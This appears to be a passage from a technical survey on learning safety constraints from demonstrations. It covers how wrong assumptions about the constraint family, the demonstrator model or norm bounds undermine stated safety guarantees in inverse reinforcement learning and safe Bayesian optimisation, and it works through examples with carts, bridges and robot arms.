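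Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. An agile version of the car had speed and turning commands of up to 1.5, and a less agile version was limited to 0.7. The researchers computed the true tube for each car numerically and compared it with the learned constraint. The learned regions resembled the tubes, with some errors that the researchers attribute to limited coverage. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Researchers often use agile systems in their experiments, which may be why many had assumed that their methods recover the obstacle itself.

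This matters when one machine uses a constraint learned from another. Suppose cars brake at 8 m/s² and trucks at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, a car needs 25 metres to stop and a truck needs 50. A constraint learned from truck drivers would make a car at that speed keep 50 metres away from a wall, twice as far as necessary. In a tight space, it might leave the car with no permitted route.

Now suppose the truck uses a constraint learned from car drivers. This is safe if its planner looks ahead using the truck's own braking ability. From 20 m/s at 30 metres from a wall, every plan ends in a forbidden state, so the planner has to brake earlier. A simpler system might check only whether the current state is permitted. The car constraint permits 20 m/s at 30 metres, so the truck would carry on and hit the wall.

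Qadri and colleagues did not test transfer experimentally but reasoned about it by comparing tubes. They conclude that a constraint learned on a moderately agile machine will be too strict for a less agile one, even if the second machine plans ahead. This seems wrong if the first machine can do everything the second can. The first could then safely follow any route that keeps the second safe, so such a route never enters the first machine's tube and the learned constraint doesn't forbid it.

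In effect, the machine's agility is another missing variable. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several different machines and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. If the tubes are nested, the result is the tube of the most agile machine, which is close to the true obstacle only if that machine is very agile.

A learner can also be wrong about the machine that gave the demonstrations. Suppose it sees a car at 20 m/s start to brake at the last possible moment, and infers the position of the wall from the stopping distance it expects, which is 200/a metres for a braking rate of a m/s². If the real rate is 8 m/s², a learner that assumes 7.9 places the wall about 0.3 metres too far away, and one that assumes 4 places it 25 metres too far away. An assumed rate that is too high puts the wall too close.

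Zhang and colleagues analyse this sensitivity for their method with a known formula. Write ψ for the parameters of the true dynamics, ψ̂ for the learner's estimate of them, and z for the solution of the inference problem, which includes the constraint's parameters. Under certain conditions,

‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ M · ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + terms of order ‖ψ − ψ̂‖²

The solution z satisfies a set of optimality conditions F(z, ψ) = 0, and M is the size of the matrix (∂F/∂z)⁻¹(∂F/∂ψ) at the estimate. M is large when the demonstrations barely determine the constraint.

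The bound covers only small errors in the dynamics, which lead to roughly proportional errors in the constraint. In the braking example, extrapolating from small errors would predict that a rate of 4 puts the wall 12.5 metres too far away, half the real error. The analysis also requires smooth functions and excludes borderline cases in which a demonstration touches the limit but isn't influenced by it. Most importantly, it assumes that the constraint's formula is correct.

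### A demonstrator with other reasons

Zhang and colleagues state a lemma that explains why a high-reward path the expert avoided is evidence of a constraint. If the expert follows the best permitted path, any path from the same starting point that would earn more must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. They tested a practical version of this rule on five simulated robots, and between 92% and 100% of the paths it picked out contained a real violation.

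But "earn more" refers to the nominal reward, which Zhang and colleagues take as known. If the expert cares about something that the nominal reward leaves out, the learner can wrongly infer that a harmless path is forbidden. Suppose there is no lion in the bridge example, and the expert likes the view from the upper bridge, which makes that bridge worth 12 to the expert instead of 9. The lower bridge is still worth 10. Ten upper crossings in a row are now unsurprising, with a probability of 28%. The learner still uses 9, so it becomes as sure as before that the lower bridge is forbidden.

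The nominal reward can also hide a real constraint. Suppose the lion is back and the upper bridge is worth 9, but the designer wrongly assumes the lower bridge is slow and gives it a nominal reward of 5. The learner then predicts that the expert will take the upper bridge whether or not the lower one is off limits. After ten upper crossings, it assigns only a 55% probability to the lower bridge being off limits.

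How much harm can a small error of this kind do? The most precise answers come from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers the demonstrator's whole reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the demonstrator model are harmless, in the sense that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies. They study three common models:

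- The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. It tolerates no misspecification at all.
- The Boltzmann model assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, with β as before. It gets the optimal policies right as long as the real demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. It gets the whole ranking right only if β is the only thing wrong.
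- The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It gets the whole ranking right only if the weight on the bonus is the only thing wrong.

None of these models can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the discount rate (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one) or about how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate expected the inferred reward to still be roughly right if these errors were small.

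Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this can fail badly. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that an error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, can produce an inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as a very large distance.

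For the discount rate, the reason is a type of reward that has no effect on behaviour. Let Φ be any function of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. Over a whole path, these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that the agent can't change. The learner therefore can't tell from behaviour whether they are part of the reward. If the learner uses a rate γ₁ and the true rate is γ₂, however, the additions no longer cancel. They leave

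(γ₁ − γ₂) · Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over the steps t of the path. The difference between the rates may be tiny, but Φ can be as large as we like, so this leftover can outweigh everything else in the reward.

The same paper proves that arbitrarily small differences in observed behaviour can correspond to rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. This applies to any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. For example, a demonstrator with a very slight preference acts almost at random, and so does one with the opposite preference.

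All these theorems concern rewards and the worst case, whereas constraint learning usually fixes the nominal reward and learns only what is forbidden. A short list of candidate regions cannot express something like Φ, so most of the worst cases disappear. Both papers say that a restricted family may avoid some of their negative results, although the 2024 paper adds that the family must contain the true reward. The protection is much weaker if the constraint can be any cost on any state and action, because a flexible cost can absorb almost anything that a reward can. Qadri and colleagues cite a result that for some classes of constraint, learning from a single task reduces to inverse reinforcement learning.

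A wrong β can also be harmful when learning constraints even if it would be harmless when learning rewards. A reward learner can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a constraint learner can't because its nominal reward is fixed. In the original bridge example, suppose the learner assumes β = 3, but the demonstrator picks a bridge at random. Two upper crossings in a row then happen one time in four, and they are enough to make the learner 99.8% sure that the lower bridge is off limits. The first lower crossing will correct this mistake, but the learner may act before it sees one.

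A more reassuring result comes from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study a learner that chooses the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations, and they measure how much worse a system performs with the learned reward than with the true one. In their main analysis, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. If the expert doesn't behave as the model assumes, their bound becomes

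loss ≲ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε

where ε is the expert's own loss compared with acting optimally for the true reward. No number of demonstrations removes ε, but it is small if the expert is nearly optimal. For an expert who is more or less random than the learner assumes, the bound on ε grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch reduces it to a quarter.

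This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Villin and colleagues assume that the family contains a reward close to the true one that explains the expert's behaviour exactly in every available environment. This assumption rules out cases where the only good explanation is far from the truth. Their result is also about rewards, but for constraints too, a small error in the demonstrator model probably does limited damage if some constraint near the true one still explains the behaviour. The posterior can't confirm that this condition holds.

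Even with a good model of what people want, a learner can wrongly infer that a place is forbidden when people just aren't interested in it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two experts crossing a six-by-six grid. One liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method received ten unlabeled paths from each expert. It sorted the paths into groups, estimated each group's preferences, and looked for forbidden squares among those that neither expert had visited. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless squares.

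The method marked these squares as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to go there. The experts' different tastes did not cause these false constraints, because the method already allowed for those differences. Differences between experts can help, since a visit from either one is enough to show that a square is permitted. The designer can ask the experts whether the squares that neither visited were forbidden or just out of the way.

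## What a stated safety guarantee assumes about the constraint family

Some constraint learners come with a mathematical proof that their output is safe. The proof usually assumes that the true constraint is in the learner's family, but this assumption may take up only half a sentence in the theorem and one line in the argument. Anyone evaluating such a system should look for this assumption first.

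### One line in a conservativeness proof

Chou and colleagues' proof for their guaranteed-safe set is short enough to give in full. Here θ denotes the constraint's unknown parameters, and F is the set of candidate values of θ that pass their test of local optimality. The test uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions and assumes that the demonstrator minimises a cost function, such as path length.

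The theorem says that every state in the guaranteed-safe set really is safe. Chou and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the proof is easier to follow in direct form:

1. Take any state x in the guaranteed-safe set. By definition, every θ in F marks x as safe.
2. The demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions under the true parameter θ*, so θ* is in F.
3. Therefore θ* marks x as safe, which means that x is safe.

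Only step 2 requires the true constraint to be in the family, because it assumes that some θ* exists. The theorem therefore begins by supposing that the form of the constraint is "known exactly". If the designer doesn't know the form, the method can add simple shapes until some combination fits, but the guarantee can fail if it stops with too few. Step 2 also requires the demonstrator to be locally optimal for the cost that the learner assumes.

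No θ* exists for the hospital carts, because no single speed limit is right for both wet and dry floors. If F contains every limit that the drivers never exceeded, 1.5 m/s is in the guaranteed-safe set. Step 1 is still correct, but step 2 is false, and the conclusion is wrong on wet floors.

The proof still holds with extra candidates. For some constraint shapes, the exact conditions are too hard to solve, so Chou and colleagues use a looser version that admits more candidates. θ* is still in F and the guaranteed-safe set can only shrink, but the answer is less informative. In one example, they let the learner consider demonstrators who want to make their path longer. Such a demonstrator could have produced the same paths with no obstacle present, so both guaranteed sets were empty.

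An empty F is more dangerous. To test a state, the program searches for a candidate that makes the state unsafe and still fits the demonstrations. If it finds none, it calls the state guaranteed safe. But if no candidate fits the demonstrations at all, every search fails and the program calls every state guaranteed safe. (The opposite test would call every state guaranteed unsafe.) A builder should therefore confirm that F has at least one member before testing any state.

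Human demonstrations are rarely exactly optimal, so F could easily be empty. For this case, Chou and colleagues turn some of the KKT conditions into penalties and look for the candidate with the smallest total penalty. The program can then return the least bad candidate, so a badly fitting family is less likely to cause an error. They say conservativeness is difficult to guarantee here, though in practice the results tend to be conservative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their robot-bartender experiment, which used five imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality.

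### "Safe with probability 1 − ε"

Planning only through guaranteed-safe states is often impossible, because the set can be tiny or broken into separate pieces. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, allow a limited amount of risk instead. They assume that the demonstrations are equally likely under every θ in F and impossible under any other. Bayes' rule then gives the constraint belief

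b(θ) = p(θ) / ∫ p(θ′) dθ′ for θ in F, and 0 otherwise

where p is the prior and the integral runs over F. The belief is simply the prior restricted to F and rescaled. A plan is acceptable if

Pr(plan is safe) = ∫ b(θ) dθ ≥ 1 − ε

where this integral runs over the constraints in F that the plan satisfies. With a flat prior, "safe with probability 95%" means that the plan satisfies 95% of F by volume. It does not mean that the plan will be safe on 95% of real occasions.

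Suppose the hospital's learner starts with a flat prior on speed limits from 0 to 3 m/s, and the drivers' top speed is again 2.0 m/s. Its belief is then flat from 2.0 to 3.0. With ε at 5%, a cart may drive at up to 2.05 m/s, since 95% of the remaining limits are at least that high. On a wet floor, this maximum is always more than twice the drivers' own limit. Setting ε to zero lowers the maximum only to 2.0 m/s.

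The prior matters too. When Chou and colleagues tried one that favours larger obstacles, the planner chose more cautious routes from the same demonstration.

They checked the stated probabilities on a simulated drone that carries a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of partly unknown size. The first plan satisfied 69.1% of the constraints in F, so it should have had no violations in 69.1% of trials. Over 500,000 trials, the numbers of violations closely matched the predictions. But in each trial they drew the "true" constraint uniformly from F, which is exactly what the belief assumes. The match is therefore good evidence that they calculated the probabilities correctly, but not that a real obstacle would be in F. The comparison with other planners has the same limitation, because it also used constraints drawn from F. Their method averaged 0.54 violations, against 1.30 for a planner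 that enforces a random sample of constraints and 9.10 for an optimistic one.

The constraint family also determines which situations the planner prepares for. In one example, a route passes two points, A and B, that might be blocked. If the planner assumes the obstacle is a single box, it rules out B being blocked when A is free, so it prepares no backup plan for that case. If that case occurs anyway, the robot has to work out a new plan on the spot, which can be slow.

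In another experiment, a robot arm did encounter something its constraint family ruled out. The family allowed only one box, which represented a shelf. The arm swung around the shelf and hit a second box that was not in its model. No single box could fit both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program switched to a family with two boxes, found a new route and reached the goal. This recovery was sensible, but the program detected the error only after a collision. It would have kept the wrong family if one larger box could have accounted for the collision.

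### A confidence level that the user chooses

The confidence-aware method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues aims for a constraint that is strict enough at the user's chosen confidence level, λ. It gives each path a feasibility φ between 0 and 1, for example the fraction of people who would judge the path safe. A neural network compares the path with every expert path and outputs two numbers, α₁ and α₂, which act roughly as counts of evidence for and against. These numbers define a Beta distribution (a standard distribution for unknown fractions) over φ. The method then replaces φ with a pessimistic value φ*, chosen so that

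P(φ ≥ φ*) = λ

At 90% confidence, φ* is the 10th percentile of the distribution. If α₁ is 10 and α₂ is 1, the mean is 0.91 but φ* is 0.79. If α₁ rises to 100, the mean is 0.99 and φ* is 0.98. This is why the constraint loosens as demonstrations accumulate. Training adjusts the network to make the expert paths probable under the demonstrator model, using φ* in place of φ.

The confidence level λ is a percentile of a distribution that the network produces, so it is only as reliable as that distribution. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues do not prove that the distribution's percentiles have the right coverage. The method also assumes that the nominal reward is known and that the experts are infallible, so λ doesn't account for the chance that either assumption is wrong. It also doesn't account for the chance that the network's inputs lack a relevant variable.

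The evidence for the confidence level is experimental. At a setting of 70%, the learned policies broke the true constraint less than 30% of the time in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method did badly. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take the low violation rates as showing that the constraints were strict enough at the chosen confidence, but a violation rate measures how often a policy breaks the true constraint, not how often training produces a strict enough constraint. Suppose every training run produces a constraint that is slightly too loose, and the resulting policy breaks the true constraint in 20% of its paths. The violation rate is below 30%, but none of the learned constraints is as strict as the true one. A direct test would count how many of the 50 training runs produced a constraint that forbids everything the true one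 does.

They also measured calibration, using 500 simulated paths, half of them feasible. The predicted probabilities were more accurate than an earlier method's in four of the five tasks and about as accurate in the pendulum task. This is a better check, but it requires knowing the true constraint. In all seven of the study's tasks, including two highway driving tasks, the true constraint was a threshold on one quantity, such as position, speed or distance to another car. We can therefore learn little from the results about constraints that depend on context or on something the network can't see.

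The direction of a guarantee's bound also matters. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a gap d between cars, where the true minimum safe gap "is at-least d, 90% of the time". Taken literally, this means d is no larger than the safe minimum 90% of the time, which is the opposite of what a cautious driver wants. They presumably meant that d is at least the safe minimum 90% of the time. They are clearer in their list of limitations, where they write that there is still no way to guarantee that the learned policy won't violate the true constraint.

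### A wrong norm bound in safe Bayesian optimisation

Researchers have measured the effect of a wrong assumption most carefully in safe Bayesian optimisation, where a program tunes a machine or a medical treatment by trying one setting at a time. The performance f(x) of each setting x is unknown, and the program must never try a setting whose performance is below a threshold h. Each candidate function f therefore defines a candidate constraint, f(x) ≥ h.

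A popular algorithm, SafeOpt, uses Gaussian process regression. After t measurements, this gives an estimate μₜ(x) of the performance at every setting and a standard deviation σₜ(x). SafeOpt only tries settings that it can show to be safe using an error bound of the form

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ · σₜ(x) for all x and t, with probability at least 1 − δ

The probability here is over the measurement noise, while f is fixed. One valid choice of βₜ is

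βₜ = B + (R/√v) · √(2 ln(det(I + Kₜ/v) / δ))

where R describes the size of the noise, v is the noise variance assumed in the regression, and Kₜ is a matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far. A function called the kernel supplies the similarities. It also defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm that measures the size of each function in it. Functions that vary rapidly tend to have a large norm. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, so the family consists of every function in the space with a norm of at most B.

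Nobody knows how to choose B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that lets a user derive a value for B from realistic knowledge of a machine. Every SafeOpt implementation they knew of avoided choosing B by replacing βₜ with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the proof.

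To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with fresh noise each time. The versions with a norm bound used a δ of 1%. The table scales final performance so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Basis for safety | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
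|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Bounds on slope and noise | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

For the same data, lowering the norm bound B from 10 to 2.5 narrows the error bound by 7.5 standard deviations on each side. With B too low, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function (13.4%) were unsafe, though the guarantee allowed at most 1%. The average unsafe rate over all 100 functions was 0.859%, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that the guarantee held. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and a user has only one function, which might be the worst one.

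Choosing a very large B isn't practical. At twice the correct value, every run was safe, but more than two thirds never got started because the algorithm couldn't show that any new setting was safe. Even the correct value stopped 30% of runs. A user who sees the algorithm stuck will be tempted to lower B until it makes progress, and the output doesn't show when B is too low.

The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set its length scale to four times the correct value, which suits a smoother function than the real one, some runs were again unsafe.

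### Replacing the norm with a slope

The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It still uses Gaussian process regression to decide which settings look promising, but not to decide which are safe. For safety it uses only a bound L on how steeply performance can change (a Lipschitz bound) and a bound E on the measurement noise. If setting x₀ gives a measurement y, LoSBO treats another setting x as safe when

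y − E − L · (distance from x₀ to x) ≥ h

The guarantee follows because the true performance at x₀ is at least y − E, and moving to x can lower it by at most L times the distance. Suppose a controller setting of 10 gives a measured performance of 5, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 and the threshold is 3. The true performance at 10 is then at least 4.5, so every setting within 0.75 of 10 is safe. If the noise and slope bounds are both correct, the guarantee always holds, with no failure probability δ.

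This also depends on a family, which now contains every function with a slope of at most L. If the slope in the example can reach 4, performance at the edge of the "safe" range could be as low as 1.5. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function by finding its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. With correct bounds on slope and noise, the proof rules out unsafe runs, so the zeros in the last row are expected. Real users can't do this. They could estimate L from measurements, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that each measurement would already have to be safe.

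A slope bound and a norm bound are both assumptions, but an engineer can at least argue about whether a slope bound is reasonable.

 Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, whereas engineers currently have no way to derive a norm bound from what they typically know. They add that practitioners must judge the slope and noise assumptions case by case. That seems right. "One unit of this setting never changes performance by more than 2" is a claim that someone who knows the machine can dispute, and "the norm is at most 10" is not. (Online conformal methods avoid the norm bound differently, by aiming for a tolerable rate of violations.)

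SafeOpt has a proof that, under its assumptions, it eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. LoSBO gives up this guarantee, although it explored well in the experiments.

### A harm bound that depends on the prior

In the work above, the crucial assumption is either a condition on the theorem or a number that the user supplies. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), it appears in the bound itself. The learner has a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability P(i), and one theory, i*, is true. The aim is to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm without knowing which theory is i*.

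The argument first shows that the data are unlikely to turn the learner strongly against the truth. If i* generates the data, the quantity 1/P(i* | data) has no tendency to rise on average. A standard inequality then says that the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ · P(i*). It follows that

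P(harm | i*) ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) · P(harm | i)] / (δ · P(i*))

because the true theory is one of those in the maximum. A sharper version discards theories that the data have made too improbable, and it requires a cut-off below δ · P(i*) so that the true theory is likely to survive.

The bound weakens as the prior probability of the truth, P(i*), shrinks. Suppose δ is 5% and we want to show that the probability of harm is at most 1%. If P(i*) is one third, then P(i | data) · P(harm | i) must be below 1 in 6,000 for every theory. If P(i*) is one in a thousand, it must be below 1 in 2 million. If P(i*) is zero, there is no bound. A flat prior over a continuous speed limit gives every exact value a probability of zero, so the bound would not apply even if the family contained the truth. A theory with the right constraint but the wrong demonstrator model doesn't count as true, because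 a true theory must also predict the data correctly.

Nobody knows which theory is i*, so a user of the formula has to assume a value for P(i*), and the program then produces a number even if the true theory is not on the list. In the bridge example, the theory "nothing is off limits" ended with a posterior probability of 1, and it predicts no harm on either bridge. With that theory's prior probability of one third in the denominator, the formula gives a probability of harm of exactly zero for the lower bridge, even on the day the lion comes back. The correct value of P(i*) was zero, because no candidate theory mentioned lions.

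### Questions to ask about a guarantee

A reader can often find the crucial assumption by searching a proof for the true parameter, which authors usually mark with a star, and for phrases such as "known exactly", "well specified" or "realisable". These questions help with the rest:

- Which sentence puts the truth in the family? It may be a condition such as "θ* is in F" or "the norm is at most B". If there is no such sentence, check whether there is a proof at all.
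- What does the probability range over? It could be measurement noise with the truth held fixed, the candidates in the family, or the paths that a policy takes. A figure of 95% means something different in each case.
- Does the promise hold for every possible truth in the family, or only on average? Ask for the worst result as well as the mean.
- Who supplies the assumed numbers, and how could they know them before the system first does anything risky?
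- Where did the true constraints in the tests come from? If the testers drew them from the family, ask for a test with one from outside it, such as a round obstacle for a learner that only considers boxes.
- What does the program return when nothing in the family fits? An error is much safer than an ordinary-looking answer.
- What exactly is supposed to be safe? A proof about a constraint or a plan doesn't cover a controller that clips corners.

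The supplier of a system can then state these assumptions in the claim itself. "This route is safe with 95% probability" might become "If the only obstacle is a single box, the demonstrator took a locally shortest path, and every box that fits the demonstrations was equally likely beforehand, this route misses the box with 95% probability." A warehouse manager who doesn't know what a posterior is can read the longer version and point out that the single-box assumption is wrong because the warehouse has two shelves.

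## Testing whether any constraint in the family explains the data

A warehouse manager can reject some wrong assumptions just by reading them, but others look reasonable to everyone, even though the demonstrations may contradict them. The posterior won't show this contradiction, so the builder also has to measure how well the best constraint in the family fits the demonstrations. The easiest first step is to check whether any constraint in the family fits them at all.

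### Feasibility

A feasibility test searches the family for at least one constraint that the demonstrators could have been obeying. If the learner uses likelihoods, the test looks for a candidate with a likelihood above zero. If the learner uses optimality conditions, as in the work of Chou and colleagues, the test looks for parameters under which every demonstration satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

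Suppose, in a variation on the hospital example, that drivers always go exactly at their limit, 2 m/s on dry floors and 1 m/s on wet ones. The learner assumes that they would like to go at 3 m/s and that a speed of v costs them (v − 3)². Its family still has a single limit θ for all floors. The KKT conditions require each trip to have a number λ, called a multiplier, that measures how strongly the limit holds the driver back:

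- v ≤ θ (the driver obeys the limit)
- λ ≥ 0 (the limit can slow the driver down but not speed the driver up)
- λ · (v − θ) = 0 (complementary slackness: the limit has an effect only on a driver who is at the limit)
- 2(v − 3) + λ = 0 (stationarity: the wish to go faster and the effect of the limit balance)

For a dry trip at 2 m/s, stationarity gives λ = 2. Since λ isn't zero, complementary slackness requires θ = 2. For a wet trip at 1 m/s, λ is 4 and θ has to be 1. No single θ works for both, so the family fails the test after two trips.

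A failure means that the family is wrong, the demonstrator model is wrong or the data contain recording errors, but the test doesn't show which. It helps to look for the smallest group of demonstrations that no candidate can explain together. Here, any dry trip and any wet trip form such a group, and comparing a few of these pairs may show what the slow trips have in common.

Chou and colleagues used a failed test to correct a constraint family in a simulation of a drone flying between two buildings. Their program began by representing the forbidden positions as one box. It found that no single box was consistent with the six demonstrations, so it added a second. But if no demonstration had gone near a third building, the program would still have stopped at two boxes.

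Passing the test is weak evidence that the family is correct. In the original hospital example, drivers choose any speed up to their limit, so every θ of at least 2.0 passes even though the family is just as wrong. The test detects fewer wrong families when the demonstrator model rules out less behavior. Chou and colleagues also show two paths bending around a rectangular obstacle, and a wall with no thickness would also make both paths locally optimal.

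### How slack hides a bad fit

The exact test can also fail when the family is right. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) notes that noise alone can leave no parameters that make every observed decision optimal. Chou and colleagues' version with penalties avoids this problem. Each demonstration's penalty is its KKT residual, which measures how far it is from satisfying the two equations. The two inequalities stay strict. For the carts, the learner minimises

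Σ over trips of |2(v − 3) + λ| + |λ · (v − θ)|

With 80 dry trips and 20 wet ones, the best θ is 2.0. Each dry trip then has a residual of 0 and each wet trip a residual of 4, for an average of 0.8.

It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is large, because the number depends on the units of the cost, and Chou and colleagues point out that the relationship between the KKT residual and how far a demonstration is from optimal is generally unknown. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) propose a measure that is easier to interpret, the suboptimality loss, which is the extra cost of what the demonstrator did compared with the best available action. They use it to learn objectives when the constraints are known, but the calculation works here too. A wet trip costs 4 and the best speed permitted by θ = 2 costs 1, so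 the loss is 3.

*Inverse Optimization* (2015) offers a score without units, for problems with a linear cost and known linear constraints:

ρ = 1 − (error of the best fit) / (average error of a set of simple candidate fits)

The denominator is the average error of the candidate fits, one for each known constraint. If the best fit misses by 1 and the candidates miss by 5 on average, ρ is 0.8. Much like R² in regression, ρ ranges from 0 for a complete lack of fit to 1 for a perfect fit. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation in Inverse Linear Optimization* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) extends the score to several observed decisions. Like R², ρ cannot fall when the designer lets more terms of the cost vary, so a higher score for a more flexible family is not evidence that the family is closer to the truth.

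A more serious difficulty is that a large residual has several possible causes. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues list a true objective outside the family, noisy measurements, and a demonstrator who settles for suboptimal decisions. They also show how to estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for suboptimal decisions as the smallest δ such that every observed decision is within δ of optimal, but only when there is no other source of error.

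In the cart example, every trip is within the tolerance when θ = 2 and δ = 3, so the residuals don't indicate a problem. The learner has attributed the slow trips to drivers who don't mind dawdling. The speeds and residuals would have been exactly the same if every floor had been dry and drivers had dawdled at 1 m/s on one trip in five.

A builder who needs slack can make it less dangerous by setting the tolerance in advance, after watching the same people somewhere the constraint is known, such as a dry corridor with a marked speed limit. It also helps to look at the individual residuals as well as their average. Clumsiness is a poor explanation if the 20 large residuals all come from mornings when the cleaners were at work.

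### Situational confidence

Bobu and colleagues make the quality of the fit part of the inference itself. Their robot learns an objective, given by a list of weights θ on features such as speed and distance to the table. Write Φ(path) for the total of each feature along a path, so that the path costs θ · Φ(path). The demonstrator model is the usual Boltzmann one:

P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β · θ · Φ(path)) / Σ exp(−β · θ · Φ(path′))

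where the sum runs over possible paths. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and update a joint distribution over both quantities:

P(θ, β | path) ∝ P(path | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

β, which Bobu and colleagues call the robot's situational confidence, describes how closely the demonstrator follows the best path. If some θ makes the demonstrated path nearly optimal, the posterior gives more probability to that θ with a high β. If no θ does, a high β would make the demonstration extremely improbable, so the posterior concentrates on low values of β for every θ. The family fails the test if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ in it.

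This works only if the weight vector θ has a fixed length. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a learner with unrestricted weights could fit the same demonstration with almost any β. Bobu and colleagues therefore require θ to have length 1. A constraint learner's nominal reward is fixed, but its β still depends on the units of that reward. Measuring the reward in cents instead of euros makes β a hundred times smaller, so a threshold on β chosen for euros is wrong for cents.

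In the bridge example, the test reveals an error that the posterior over constraints did not reveal. After ten upper crossings and one lower crossing, "nothing is off limits" was the only candidate left. Under this candidate, the expert should take the lower bridge more often for any β above zero, but the expert almost always took the upper one. If β can be 0, 1 or 3, with equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of β = 0 is 99.7%. The learner can therefore explain the expert's choices only as random, although the expert was following a strict rule about lions.

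Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. To make the calculation practical, the researchers used a grid of values for θ and β and replaced the sum over all paths with a sum over 1,500 sampled ones.

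| Instruction to the participants | Does the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Correct objective with high β in 10 of 12 cases | Correct objective, with a lower β |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low β, no objective stands out (example shown) | More weight on the lowest β |
| Keep away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" on one path, low β on another | Fairly low β, with a slight preference for "avoid the laptop" |
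| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several objectives look plausible (example shown) | Correct objective, with a reasonably high β |

The first two rows are what a designer would hope for. In the third, some participants' paths happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies. The robot had no feature for bodies, but its laptop feature explained these paths very well, so its confidence was high even though the feature was wrong. Other participants' paths ignored the laptop, which kept the combined confidence down. The test detected the missing feature only because the demonstrations varied enough to break the correlation between avoiding the laptop and avoiding bodies.

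The fourth row shows a weak result even though the family was correct. The table feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the optimal path drops to the table immediately and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot treated their motions as poor attempts to keep the cup close to the table.

A low β can therefore result from either a clumsy demonstrator or a missing feature. In the laptop task, the most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 combined, because two participants had come too close to the laptop. In a simulation, the demonstrator avoided a human body perfectly, but the robot had no feature for bodies and gave the most weight to the lowest values of β. More demonstrations may help distinguish the two cases, since they made the correct objective clearer in the table task and lowered β further in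 the body task with the original starting position.

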